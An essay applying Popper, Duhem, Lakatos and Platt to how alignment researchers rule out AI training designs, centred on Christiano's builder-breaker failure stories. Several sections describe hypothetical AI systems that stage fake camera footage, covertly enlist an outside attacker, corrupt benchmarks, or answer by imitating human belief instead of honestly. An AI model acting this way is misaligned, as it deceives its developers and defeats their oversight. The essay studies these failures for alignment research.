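# Eliminative Induction and Strong Inference in the Search for AI Alignment Designs

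## Searching for an alignment method by ruling out candidates

AI alignment is the problem of building an AI system that does what its developers intend. This is difficult because developers do not write a modern system's behaviour by hand. They choose a training procedure, which adjusts a very large number of internal parameters until the system's outputs score well on some measure. Many settings of those parameters can score equally well in training but produce different behaviour in use, and developers cannot tell from the scores alone which setting the training has found.

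A design is a candidate method for building a system that does what its developers intend. Training a system on people's ratings of its behaviour is a design, and so is a two-page sketch of a training procedure that nobody has run. Designs that share a feature, such as reliance on human ratings, form a family. The space of designs is all the designs anyone could consider, including those nobody has thought of yet.

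Alignment researchers often search for an alignment method by proposing a design, finding a way it would fail, discarding it and trying another. Whether this brings them closer to a solution depends on what people can learn by elimination, a question with a long history outside AI. The philosopher Karl Popper addressed it in his theory of falsification, and the biophysicist John Platt addressed it in a procedure he named strong inference. In an older tradition, eliminative induction, people infer that a candidate is right after ruling out its rivals. All of these accounts concern hypotheses about how the world already is, whereas a design is something people have yet to build.

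### Propose, break, revise

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes this approach unusually explicitly. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, alternates between devising an alignment algorithm and devising a plausible story about how it fails. He cares most about failures in which an AI system is "egregiously misaligned", meaning that it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. A design also fails if it is uncompetitive, meaning roughly that it costs so much more than an ordinary system, or does so much less, that others will build the ordinary system instead.

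He starts from a simple training method with no special safeguards and proposes a design that should avoid its known problems. Then he looks for a failure story, a sequence of events that begins with the design and ends in one of those two failures without contradicting anything he knows about the world. The story does not have to be likely. In the discussion under his post, he said he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise, a low bar that other researchers dispute. He tests each story by adding detail, since contradictions tend to appear only when the events are concrete.

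Once he has a story, or while he is still looking for one, he tries to make it cover a whole class of designs. If no story covers the class, he specifies the design in more detail, because a specific proposal gives him more to attack.

He then uses the failure stories to work out what the next design has to handle. If he can't think of a new design, he checks the stories for inconsistencies and may add an explicit assumption about the world that rules some of them out. If he is still stuck, he tries to combine the stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he would also count as success. The best outcome is a precise design for which he cannot tell any failure story. He writes that researchers should then implement it and see how it behaves.

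Christiano judges designs by a worst-case standard, discarding a design if anyone can tell a plausible story of how it would fail. He adopted this standard partly for practical reasons. Finding one story of failure is often easier than working out how an algorithm would behave in practice, so a researcher can assess many designs quickly. Researchers can also use simple or extreme toy cases, since a design that works in the worst case has to work in those too. A design that survives has a good chance of working in future systems whose details nobody can yet predict.

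### Human feedback and the staged video

The simplest design that Christiano breaks is training on human feedback. The AI system in his example observes the world through cameras and controls motors. Developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show if the system takes a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the developers train a second model to predict the ratings. Once deployed, the system searches for a plan that leads to a future people would rate highly.

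Let *v*(*a*) be the predicted video for a plan *a*, and let *R* be the predicted rating of a video. The system looks for the plan with the highest *R*(*v*(*a*)). The developers care about the state of the world that the plan produces, but that state affects the score only through the video. Two plans with identical videos get identical scores, even if one of them ends in disaster.

The failure story depends on this gap. Suppose the predictive model contains more accurate information about the world than the raters have. Some plans will then gain influence in ways that the model's predictions account for but that no rater could notice or follow. Such a plan can use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show a fiction, which can look much better than any future the system could really produce because it does not have to come true. The search ranks plans only by predicted rating, so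 it selects the plan that stages the fiction.

Christiano then adds details to see whether the story contradicts anything he knows. Perhaps the plan changes some configuration files, which opens a security hole that nobody understands, and also sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Or perhaps the developers wanted help designing a computing cluster, and the system corrupts the benchmarks they use to estimate the cluster's performance. He thinks a failure like this is fairly likely eventually, though far from certain, and that it might take a long time to appear. He still concludes that human feedback cannot handle the worst plausible situation, because he finds no contradiction in the story, and he looks for another method.

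### Amplification and the information that assistants cannot reach

The raters in that story failed because they could not see what a plan was doing. Iterated amplification is meant to fix this by training AI assistants to help people evaluate outcomes. A person with several assistants can split a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to match the team's answers, and repeat the process with the better assistant. If it works, an assistant warns the rater that the innocent-looking email gives a stranger control of the cameras.

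The story against amplification depends on an idea from an earlier essay, *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020). Christiano imagined a model that predicts very well what a person, Alice, will say next. The model might make these predictions using a detailed representation of Alice's thoughts, yet offer no direct way to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" Developers can check the predictions against what Alice says, but they have no comparable check on the representation. Christiano calls this kind of information inaccessible.

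*My research methodology* presents the idea as a failure story. An AI system learns to model the physical world from a lot of video. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters step by step to reduce error, searches over many possible models of physics and finds a good one, perhaps a complicated mixture of low-level physics and high-level abstractions. This model predicts what the cameras will show and also what happens off screen, such as what code is running on a particular computer. The off-screen predictions are economically valuable and have no close substitute.

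Amplification would need to break the work of finding this model into pieces small enough for an assistant, which it cannot do in the story. The search through possible models was far more complex than anything the trained system can do when it answers a question, and its intermediate results are too numerous and complicated to store in the system's parameters. So assistants, even working as a team, cannot retrace the search or explain to the raters what the model contains.

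If the developers don't rely on the model, their system is uncompetitive. If they do, the system may again find a plan that stages the video, with computers outside the cameras' view taking over the cameras. The raters, even with their assistants, cannot access the off-screen information that would expose the plan.

Christiano applies this failure story to amplification and to other designs in which AI assistants extend human judgement. These include debate, where AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, where people use assistants they have already trained to help evaluate the next system. His next candidate, imitative generalisation, also turned out to have a failure story.

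In the comments under the post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that people had raised a similar objection to amplification years before, using the example of translating between two languages when each helper knows only one. Christiano recalled discussing this example at a workshop in about 2016, and said that until the middle of 2017 he still thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes. He added that there is no clear line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. A counterexample can therefore be known for some time before anyone treats it as fatal, and whether the next proposal is a repair or a replacement depends partly on how it is described.

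### Builder and breaker

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the procedure as a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who describes how they might fail, hence the name builder-breaker. The running example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors. The system contains a predictor, which forecasts what the camera will show. The researchers want to train a reporter, which would truthfully answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

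In one round, the builder proposes training the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence, hoping it will also answer harder questions honestly. The breaker describes a test case in which the predictor and the human evaluators model the world in different terms. The builder says a good reporter would translate the predictor's information into human terms. The breaker replies that training might instead produce a bad reporter, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both reporters give the same answers on the training cases, so there is no evident reason why training would favour the honest one. The builder may still argue that the scenario is implausible. If that argument holds, the breaker has to find another counterexample; otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy.

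The breaker first tries to defeat a whole category of strategies at once, and the builder adds details only if that proves difficult. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) took the same approach to other people's ideas in a contest in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* sorted about 90 per cent of the 197 entries into families by the counterexample that defeats them. One family rewarded reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening in the vault, since a reporter that only imitates human belief gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. The counterexample was a reporter that picks its answers at random from the possibilities consistent with the video. This reporter earns the reward without being honest, and it defeats every version of the idea that ARC listed. ARC was surprised by how much the entries converged, mostly on approaches its staff had already considered.

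### Use of the procedure in 2025 and 2026

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account from December, reports that ARC's agenda has shifted since its work on latent knowledge and now centres on what ARC calls the matching sampling principle. According to the text accompanying *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, the principle is that if random sampling can estimate some quantity, then an algorithm that exploits the structure of the system should be able to estimate it at least as well. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that the purpose is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This change in what ARC studies doesn't show how far its staff still use failure stories to test their ideas.

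Outside ARC, people recommend the procedure as advice. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski suggested playing the game on the whole alignment problem before settling on a part of it, and said that the method is to some extent just how philosophy is ordinarily done. A November 2025 post advising researchers on the hardest parts of alignment links to his essay, so people still point newcomers to the method, though it is unclear how many researchers follow it.

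Some recent searches for alignment methods rank candidates by measured performance, whereas Christiano's procedure would discard any method with a plausible failure story, however well it scored. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to mitigate ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the starting model's safety score and a perfect score it closed. They also put the best method through a behavioural audit and tried it on a model 4.5 times larger.

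The explicit game, with its worst-case standard, is one approach among several in 2026, and there is little evidence that researchers still practise it. The looser habit of proposing a method, finding where it fails and replacing it does not depend on the game or its name.

### Elimination as an argument

Demski states the case for the procedure in a phrase. The game makes incremental progress, he writes, by "mapping the space of possibilities and marking regions which won't work". Spelled out, the reasoning needs four premises:

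1. There is a space of designs to search.
2. The space contains at least one working design.
3. A counterexample removes a design, or a family of designs, from the space for good.
4. Each removal brings the searcher nearer to a working design.

The conclusion is that a researcher who keeps finding counterexamples is making progress towards a solution, even if every design so far has failed.

At the core of this is a form of inference that logicians call disjunctive syllogism: A or B; not A; so B. Someone who knows that the keys are in the coat or the drawer, and finds the coat empty, can conclude that they are in the drawer. The form is valid, which means that whenever the premises are true the conclusion is true as well. It also extends to longer lists. Let A, B and C stand for the claims that three particular designs work:

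- A or B or C.
- Not A. So B or C.
- Not B. So C.

The opening line comes from premises 1 and 2, which supply a list of candidates and the assurance that something on it works. Counterexamples supply the lines that begin with "not". By premise 3, those lines stay true. This matters because the last step relies on both "not A" and "not B". If A came back into consideration after the researcher had ruled out B, the conclusion would be "A or C". A counterexample to a family of candidates establishes several "not" lines at once.

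Premise 4 applies while more than one candidate remains, as is now the case in alignment research. Suppose the list has *N* designs and *w* of them work. A researcher who picks one at random succeeds with probability *w*/*N*. After counterexamples have ruled out *k* flawed designs, the probability is *w*/(*N* − *k*). With ten designs, one of which works, ruling out four raises the chance from one in ten to one in six. On a list like this, "nearer" means that a larger share of the remaining candidates would work.

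## What a single failure refutes in Popper's account

Each counterexample in an argument by elimination supplies a negative premise, "not X". How much that premise rules out depends on the claim the counterexample contradicts, and Karl Popper built a theory of science on this point. Popper (1959) argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, that observation can show a scientific theory to be false but can never show it to be true.

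### Laws and existence claims

A scientific law is a universal statement, meaning that it covers every case of some kind, everywhere and at all times. Nobody can prove the universal statement "All ravens are black" by looking, because nobody can search the whole world, past and future, for a raven of another colour. But one white raven refutes it by modus tollens, the rule that if *p* follows from *t*, and *p* is false, then *t* is false.

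A law can be restated as a denial that something exists. The conservation of energy becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine", so anyone who accepts that such a machine is running in a particular workshop has to give up the law. A single observation can prove but not refute an existential statement, which asserts that something of a certain kind exists. One white raven proves "There are white ravens", but no number of black ravens refutes it, since a white one may be somewhere nobody has looked.

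Popper described an asymmetry between verifying and falsifying universal statements. An observation concerns particular things at particular times, so a report of it can contradict a universal statement but never imply one.

Popper counted a theory as falsified only when people had found an effect that contradicts it and that others can reproduce by following instructions. A stray observation was not enough. Physicists sometimes see an effect for a while and then can never get it again. By this standard, a system's misbehaviour in a laboratory refutes very little if it happened once and nobody can recreate it, but much more if researchers know how to produce it again.

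### Corroboration without probability

Popper calls a theory corroborated when it has withstood serious attempts to refute it. We say how well corroborated it is by describing the tests it has withstood. Some philosophers wanted a number for how probable the theory had become, but Popper thought the question was misconceived.

One of his reasons is a regress. Getting from "it has passed every test so far" to "it will probably pass the next one" requires a principle that connects past cases with future ones. That principle is itself universal, so observation cannot prove it. If it is only probable, its probability needs support from another principle of the same kind, and so on. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the book's opening chapter, Popper called the difficulties of inductive logic insurmountable and said the same of the milder view that induction yields "reliability" or "probability".

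He also denied that scientific theories can have any positive probability, a view he restated in a sequel, *Realism and the Aim of Science*. A calculation shows how a universal claim might have probability zero. Suppose that each case has an independent chance *q* of conforming to a law, with *q* below 1. The chance that *n* cases all conform is *q*ⁿ. With *q* at 0.99 and a thousand cases, this is about one in 23,000, and it approaches zero as the number of cases grows without limit.

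The calculation is easier to answer than the regress because it assumes that the cases are independent. Someone who thinks a common cause makes all ravens black can reject that assumption, give the law a substantial probability from the start and raise it with each black raven observed.

Christiano's expectations for a successful design come close to what Popper calls corroboration. In *My research methodology*, he writes that he does not expect a proof of safety, and that at best there would be convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing to find a plausible failure story". On Popper's account, he could report those years in full but could not use them to assign a probability that the design is safe.

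This is a problem for anyone deciding whether to switch a system on, because that person wants to know how it will behave next time. Popper's *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2025) counts practical technological applications among the tests of a theory. But an application tests a design only once people are using it, which is too late if they cannot undo the failure. Whether surviving tests can justify a probability that a design will work next time depends partly on how good the testers are at finding flaws.

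### One design or a whole family

Claims about designs can be universal or existential too. Let *S*(*d*, *c*) mean that design *d* is safe in circumstance *c*.

- "Design *D* is safe in every circumstance of type *C*" means that *S*(*D*, *c*) holds for every *c* in *C*.
- "Some design in family *F* is safe" means that there is a *d* in *F* for which *S*(*d*, *c*) holds for every *c* in *C*.

A single failure refutes the claim about *D*, but the claim about the family survives any number of failed designs as long as there are others left to try. A researcher who has broken fifty designs that rely on human ratings has ruled out those fifty, but somebody can still propose another. The failures may well make the family look less promising, but that inference is weaker than refutation and needs its own assumptions.

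The family claim is also harder to prove than "There are white ravens". One white raven proves that claim, but producing one design doesn't prove the family claim, because "this design is safe" is itself a universal claim. So observations of particular cases can't prove the family claim, and they can refute it only if the family is small enough to go through member by member.

Popper classed isolated existential claims as metaphysical, meaning that experience could not refute them. He didn't think them meaningless, and he noted that some metaphysical ideas, such as early atomism, had helped science. His example of how an existential claim becomes useful is the discovery of hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. Chemists looked for it in vain until Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict several of its properties. Similarly, researchers can't work out where to look from the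 bare claim that a safe design exists. A theory of what a safe design must be like can guide their search, and people can find mistakes in the theory.

Refuting the family claim requires an argument that covers the whole family. The usual way is to find a feature that every member has and show that any design with that feature fails in some circumstance. Christiano's story of the staged video does this, because it applies to any design that ranks plans only by how people would rate the predicted video. He suggests that the system might use a particular search method and that developers might spend a tenth of their budget on human evaluations, but the problem remains if both details are changed. If the failure had depended on the budget, a design with more money for evaluation would have avoided it.

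### Failures that exist only on paper

In Popper's account, people refute a theory by accepting a statement of fact that contradicts it. Christiano made up his story of a system that sends an innocent-looking email to an attacker, so nobody has to accept it as fact. The story can still refute a universal claim if the claim covers possible circumstances as well as actual ones.

Under the worst-case standard, *C* contains every circumstance consistent with what researchers know about the world. A single consistent story in which the design fails therefore refutes the claim that it is safe in every circumstance of type *C*. The weaker claim that the design would be safe in the circumstances developers actually meet is still open. People who say that a failure story has "refuted human feedback" can easily confuse the two claims.

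The refutation also depends on the story being consistent, which is hard to judge. Popper himself misjudged the consistency of an imaginary experiment with two crossing beams of particles, which he offered in his book against Werner Heisenberg's interpretation of quantum theory. He wanted to show that the theory allows exact predictions of a particle's position and momentum together. Albert Einstein criticised the argument, and Popper later added a note conceding that the experiment fails. The measurements he relied on reveal a particle's path only between one measurement and the next, and he had traced the path back to a time before the first measurement.

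Something similar happened with Christiano's story against imitative generalisation. In that design, developers search for a model of the world that people can understand and that predicts the data. They hope people can use it to tell whether someone has hacked a camera. In the story, the AI system learns to simulate the world atom by atom and reads its predictions off the simulation. Any model that lets a person make the same predictions must include all the low-level facts. Adding high-level facts, such as how the atoms relate to things people care about, makes the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out.

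Christiano then noticed that the story was impossible, because the computer would have to simulate a world containing itself in full detail. He rewrote the story with a simpler but still alien model, found that the basic problem remained, and went back to looking for a better design. The counterexample still held in a weaker form, but if it hadn't, the design would have gone back on the list.

### The Duhem problem

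A prediction rarely follows from a single statement. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem drew attention to this in the early twentieth century, and Gillies calls the result the Duhem thesis in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*. *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) quotes two parts of it: a physicist can only test a group of hypotheses together, and when the prediction fails, the experiment does not show which of them to change.

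Suppose that a prediction *p* follows from a hypothesis *H* together with assumptions *A* and *B*. If *p* turns out false, modus tollens gives:

- not (*H* and *A* and *B*)
- so: not *H*, or not *A*, or not *B*.

A failed prediction leaves a list of assumptions that could be false, and finding the false one is another problem of elimination. Duhem (1954), in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, thought that sciences without mathematical theories could compare their deductions with the facts by very simple rules, but that the comparison was harder in physics.

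Popper accepted that a false prediction refutes the whole system from which it was derived, and that a part of the system escapes refutation only if the prediction did not depend on it. He wrote that scientists often have to guess which part is wrong, and that the best guess can be a part no one had suspected, as when Einstein changed the concept of simultaneity. Duhem offered no rule for finding the error either. According to Milena Ivanova's *Duhem and Holism*, he held that scientists ultimately rely on intuition, although later philosophers have proposed strategies for locating the error.

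*Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* (Joy, 1979) argues that Duhem's view does not imply that a determined person can save any hypothesis by blaming something else. Even if an experiment does not single out *H* as false, there may be no believable change to *A* or *B* that would give the right prediction.

Suppose developers build the human-feedback system and predict that it will leave its cameras alone, but it hijacks them. Their prediction assumed that they had implemented the design correctly, both in writing the code and in collecting the ratings. It also assumed that the trained rating model judges unfamiliar videos as people would. Finally, it assumed that the idea behind the design is right, that a plan is safe if people rate its predicted video highly.

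The developers can tell some of these causes apart by showing people the video that won. If people dislike it, the rating model predicted their ratings incorrectly, perhaps because of a bug or because training did not work as assumed. Having a second team write its own code from the same description would help to tell which. If people love the video even though it is a fake, the idea is at fault, and better code and more accurate predictions of their ratings won't help.

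A failure on paper avoids part of this problem. Christiano can stipulate that the code has no bugs and that the rating model predicts people perfectly, and the staged video still gets the highest rating. This isolates the idea more cleanly than most experiments could. But the story also assumes, for instance, that the predictive model has information the raters lack and that the system can produce a convincing fake, and a defender of the design can dispute those assumptions.

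### What to do with a counterexample

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Imre Lakatos (1963) studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. He first presented the paper in Popper's seminar in London. It is a classroom dialogue about Leonhard Euler's conjecture that every polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, satisfies *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

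The teacher offers a proof by imagining that the polyhedron is hollow and made of rubber, cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat. The teacher then divides the flat network into triangles and removes them one at a time, keeping count of corners, edges and faces. A pupil responds with a cube that has a cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the formula gives 4, and nobody can stretch it flat after removing a face.

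Lakatos calls a counterexample global if it refutes the conjecture and local if it refutes a step of the proof. The hollow cube is both. Removing a triangle from the middle of the flattened network of an ordinary cube is only a local counterexample, because it breaks a step in the teacher's proof but the cube still satisfies the formula. The same distinction applies to arguments for designs. One step in the case for human feedback is that raters can recognise the important effects of any plan. A harmful plan that they cannot follow breaks this step. The system is still safe if its search never chooses that plan, but in the staged-video story it does.

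One pupil wants to surrender by dropping the conjecture and trying something completely different. Christiano comes close to this when he gives up on human feedback, though he still uses the failure story to guide the next design.

Another pupil redefines the counterexample away, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. He says the hollow cube was never a polyhedron, and produces a new definition each time a classmate finds another awkward solid. An exasperated classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. A defender of human feedback could likewise say that a rating of a faked video isn't really feedback on the outcome, so the hijacked system was never trained on human feedback in the proper sense. This makes "training on human feedback is safe" true by definition, but the developers still have the same code and no control of their cameras.

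Some arguments about definitions are reasonable. The teacher in Lakatos's dialogue points out that a counterexample is objective criticism only if people agree on what the terms mean. If a builder and a breaker haven't agreed on what counts as a failure, they will end up settling it during an argument, when each has a reason to prefer one answer.

A third response is to keep the conjecture and add a condition. In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, Lakatos has a pupil claim that the formula holds for all polyhedra except those with cavities or tunnels. When somebody mentions two tetrahedra joined along an edge, the pupil adds another exception. The teacher asks how he can be sure that he has listed them all. The mathematicians Simon Lhuilier and Joseph Gergonne were apparently sure of their own list in 1812–13, but it lacked the joined tetrahedra, which another author noticed about twenty years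 later. Lakatos compares their confidence with the belief that one can list every possible explanation of a phenomenon and prove the remaining one by eliminating the others.

A developer could treat human feedback in the same way, first declaring it safe except when a plan edits camera settings, then adding an exception for plans that edit them through an outside attacker. The pupil then retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes, and a developer might similarly retreat to tasks that involve no computers. The teacher warns that such a domain may exclude many good cases and still contain a bad one.

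The teacher prefers to find the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and make it a condition of the conjecture, which then covers only polyhedra that can be stretched flat after a face is removed. For human feedback, the condition would be that raters can recognise every important effect of a plan from its predicted video. This rules out the staged video and any other scenario in which raters miss the harm. The next designer also learns from the condition what to provide, and AI assistants that explain plans to raters are one attempt to provide it.

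Such conditions can still be incomplete. A pupil places a small cube on top of a larger one, and the resulting solid satisfies the teacher's new condition but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The ring-shaped face around the small cube causes the failure, so the teacher has to add a condition about faces.

Mathematics is only a partial guide here. A theorem that covers only some polyhedra is still a theorem, but a design that is safe under some condition is safe in practice only if that condition holds where the system is used. Developers have to make the condition hold, confirm that it does, or leave the system off. Christiano thinks stating such assumptions precisely is valuable, and doing so at least lets other people dispute them.

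### When a patch is ad hoc

Patches have a bad reputation because someone determined to keep a theory can always find one. Popper admitted that logic permits this, but he proposed a rule of method that scientists should accept an added hypothesis only if it makes the theory easier to refute. The repaired theory must rule out something the old one allowed, which gives scientists new predictions to test.

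Popper gave Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle in physics as a good example. His bad example was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that objects contract slightly as they move, which reconciled existing theory with an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley. Popper wrote that the proposal had no testable consequences, but he later called this a mistake and credited the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum with the correction. He then said only that the proposal was less testable than special relativity. So a hypothesis can be more or less ad hoc.

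Some patches to the human-feedback design are clearly ad hoc by this rule. If a developer forbids the system from editing the configuration files in Christiano's story, the only new prediction is that the system will not edit those files, which the developer has just arranged by hand.

Iterated amplification is also a patch, since it keeps the ratings and adds assistants. But it leads to a new prediction, that raters with assistants will catch tampering that unaided raters miss. Researchers could test this by planting harmful plans among ordinary ones and comparing how many each group finds. The prediction could easily be false, so the patch is not ad hoc. A repair can satisfy Popper's rule and still be wrong, though, and this one could still fail if the assistants cannot reach off-screen information.

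Lakatos's preferred repair fits the rule less well. Adding a condition to a universal claim reduces the number of cases that could refute it, so "safe wherever raters can recognise every important effect" is by itself a weaker claim than "safe everywhere". It becomes a better claim if its supporters add that hidden effects cause the failures. Failures should then appear when researchers hide an important effect from the raters and disappear when they reveal it, which the original claim gave no reason to expect. Conditions that come from a broken step in the argument tend to suggest such a test, unlike most lists of past accidents.

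Patching is therefore not always ad hoc, though many patches are. When a patch is not ad hoc, Popper's advice was to treat the modified theory as a new one and test it from the beginning. For alignment designs, this means that the counterexample still counts against the old version, while the patched version is a new, untested candidate. The patched version may also have faults that the old one lacked. For example, assistants added to help raters can mislead them. Since a patch can take a minute to write, a family of designs can grow faster than anyone can find counterexamples to its members one at a time.

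## Platt's strong inference and tests between rivals

When a single hypothesis fails a test, scientists learn that either the hypothesis or something they assumed along with it is wrong. John Platt wanted them to learn more from each experiment. If they start with several hypotheses that predict different results, any result will rule out at least one of them.

Platt described strong inference in *Science* in 1964. He thought that some sciences were advancing perhaps ten times faster than others, and his main examples of fast ones were molecular biology and high-energy physics. People usually explained such differences by the difficulty of the subject, the quality of the researchers or the size of their grants. Platt agreed that these mattered, but he thought the main cause was that researchers in the fast fields used this method systematically and taught it to their students.

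### The procedure and its roots

Strong inference has four steps:

1. Devise alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise a crucial experiment, meaning one with several possible outcomes, each of which would exclude at least one hypothesis as nearly as possible.
3. Carry out the experiment carefully enough to get a clean result.
4. Return to the start with the hypotheses that remain, divide them into more specific ones, and repeat.

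Platt compared this to climbing a tree and choosing a branch at every fork. Chemistry students do something similar when they identify an unknown sample. They add a reagent, then choose the next one based on the colour of any solid that forms.

An experiment can be very precise and still fail the second step. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom and Erwin Schrödinger's later one predict exactly the same value for the Rydberg constant, a number that describes the light atoms emit. Measuring the constant to more decimal places cannot help choose between them. Platt suggested asking what experiment could disprove each hypothesis and what hypothesis each experiment disproves.

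Platt took the idea of exclusion from the English philosopher Francis Bacon, who in 1620 described "instances of the fingerpost", named after the signs at a fork in the road. Bacon proposed one experiment to test whether bodies are heavy by their own nature or because the Earth attracts them. He suggested taking two clocks, one driven by weights and one by a spring, to the top of a tall steeple. If the Earth's attraction causes weight and grows weaker with distance, the weight-driven clock should run slower there than the spring-driven one. If weight belongs to the body itself, the two clocks should still agree.

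The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin first proposed the method of working with several hypotheses at once in 1890. Jewett (2005), in *What's wrong with single hypotheses?*, quotes his warning that people who offer an explanation soon feel a parent's affection for it and press the facts to fit. Chamberlin wanted scientists to consider several explanations so that no single one would become the favourite. Platt added that this also makes scientific disputes less personal, because when each scientist has only one hypothesis, excluding it means defeating a colleague. When two people play the builder-breaker game, it addresses this attachment in a different way, by having someone other than the inventor attack the design.

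### How bacteria copy their DNA

One of Platt's examples concerns DNA, the molecule that carries hereditary information. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that it consists of two chains wound around each other, and that each chain determines what the other must be. A cell could then copy the molecule by separating the chains and building a new partner for each. The biologist Max Delbrück doubted this, because the chains would have to untwist at enormous speed. Weber, in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, describes the three hypotheses that biologists were considering by the middle of the decade:

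- Semi-conservative copying: each new molecule has one old chain and one new chain.
- Conservative copying: the old molecule stays whole, and the copy is entirely new.
- Dispersive copying, Delbrück's proposal: every molecule is a patchwork of old and new pieces.

These hypotheses differ on where the atoms of the old molecule end up. To track those atoms, Meselson and Stahl (1958, *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*) grew bacteria for 14 generations on a heavy form of nitrogen, so that nearly all the nitrogen in the DNA was heavy. Then they added a tenfold excess of ordinary nitrogen and took samples as the population grew, doubling about every 50 minutes.

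To weigh the DNA, they broke the cells open and spun the contents in a salt solution for 20 hours at 44,770 revolutions per minute. Spinning makes the solution denser towards the outside, and DNA collects in a band where the solution's density matches its own. Heavy and light DNA differ in density by less than 1 per cent, but they form clearly separate bands. The hypotheses predict different patterns:

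| Hypothesis | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-conservative | All intermediate | Half intermediate, half light |
| Conservative | Half heavy, half light | One quarter heavy, three quarters light |
| Dispersive | All intermediate | One band, between intermediate and light |

After one generation, Meselson and Stahl found only DNA of intermediate density, contrary to the conservative hypothesis. After two generations, they found equal amounts of intermediate and light DNA, contrary to the dispersive hypothesis. They also heated the intermediate DNA to 100 °C for half an hour. It separated into two kinds of subunit, each with about half the original molecular weight, whose densities differed by about as much as they expected for fully heavy and fully light material. If old and new pieces had been mixed along both chains, the subunits would have had similar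 densities.

The result was still not a strict refutation. Meselson and Stahl warned that they had not shown that the subunits were single chains. Weber points out that someone could have saved the conservative hypothesis by supposing that old heavy molecules had joined end to end with new light ones, which would also produce an intermediate density. Meselson's student Ron Rolfe ruled this out about five years later by breaking the DNA into fragments with sound waves. The fragments kept the intermediate density, whereas molecules joined end to end should have yielded separate heavy and light pieces.

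Duhem's problem arises here too, because every prediction in the table also depends on assumptions about the apparatus. At least one of those assumptions was false, since the needle used to load the samples had broken the DNA into much shorter pieces than the experimenters realised. This did no harm because their method separates molecules by density, not length, but Weber calls the experimenters lucky.

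He concludes that elimination alone cannot explain why nearly all biologists found the experiment convincing. In his view, they accepted semi-conservative copying because it explained the bands without extra assumptions, while its rivals needed them. If he is right, even one of Platt's best cases relied partly on a judgement about which explanation was better, and the case against the rivals was as strong as it was because the assumptions needed to save them were far-fetched.

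### Why Platt thought the method fast

Platt claimed that no method of exploring the unknown is faster than strong inference. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses is true. Each test divides the remaining hypotheses into two groups and shows which group contains the true one. If the groups are always equal in size, 512 hypotheses remain after one test, 256 after two, and one after ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

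Now suppose that each test picks out a single hypothesis and shows only whether it is the true one. If the true hypothesis is number *i* on the list, the scientist reaches it after *i* tests, except that the last one needs no test of its own once the other 1,023 have failed. The average number of tests is:

(1 + 2 + … + 1,023 + 1,023) / 1,024 ≈ 512

Information theory explains the difference. An answer that divides the possibilities evenly provides one bit of information, and finding one hypothesis among 1,024 takes ten bits. At the start of the search, the answer to "Is it this one?" is almost always no, so it provides only about 0.011 bits on average.

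The calculation assumes that the truth is on the list, that the hypotheses exclude one another, that a test exists which divides the list in half, and that every test gives the right answer. A single wrong result leads the search into a branch that does not contain the truth. If each of the ten tests has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 per cent. This is one reason to insist on a clean result, or at least to check important exclusions twice.

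Running fewer tests can take longer. Ten experiments that last a year each are slower than 512 that last an afternoon each. Christiano's failure stories are closer to the afternoon experiments.

Platt's favourite fields also had short lists of candidates. He quoted the physicist Leo Szilard, who told a conference in 1958 that if biologists thought about how cells could make proteins, they would find only about five possible ways, not fifty. With five candidates, removing them one at a time is not much slower than halving the list. Much of the gain in such a field may come from the thinking that shortens the list before the first experiment.

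### Critics of the history and the logic

In *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001) object that Platt never showed that successful sciences use his method more often than unsuccessful ones. They add that more detailed histories of his examples do not support his account of them, and that scientists have made important discoveries by other methods.

The objection about comparison is the most damaging to Platt's claim about speed. He started with fields that were doing well and described how their members reasoned. To show that the method caused the success, he would have needed to compare these fields with slower ones and account for each subject's difficulty. He did acknowledge that the nature of a field affects whether people in it adopt the method. He also said that the great syntheses of Isaac Newton and James Clerk Maxwell stood outside any rule.

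O'Donohue and Buchanan also raise logical objections. They argue that nobody can list every possible hypothesis, that Duhem's problem makes crucial experiments inconclusive, and that Platt left it unclear how to carry out his steps. They also say he neglected background knowledge, which scientists need to formulate a problem at all. For example, Watson and Crick's model gave Meselson and Stahl a reason to ask where the two strands of a DNA molecule go when it replicates.

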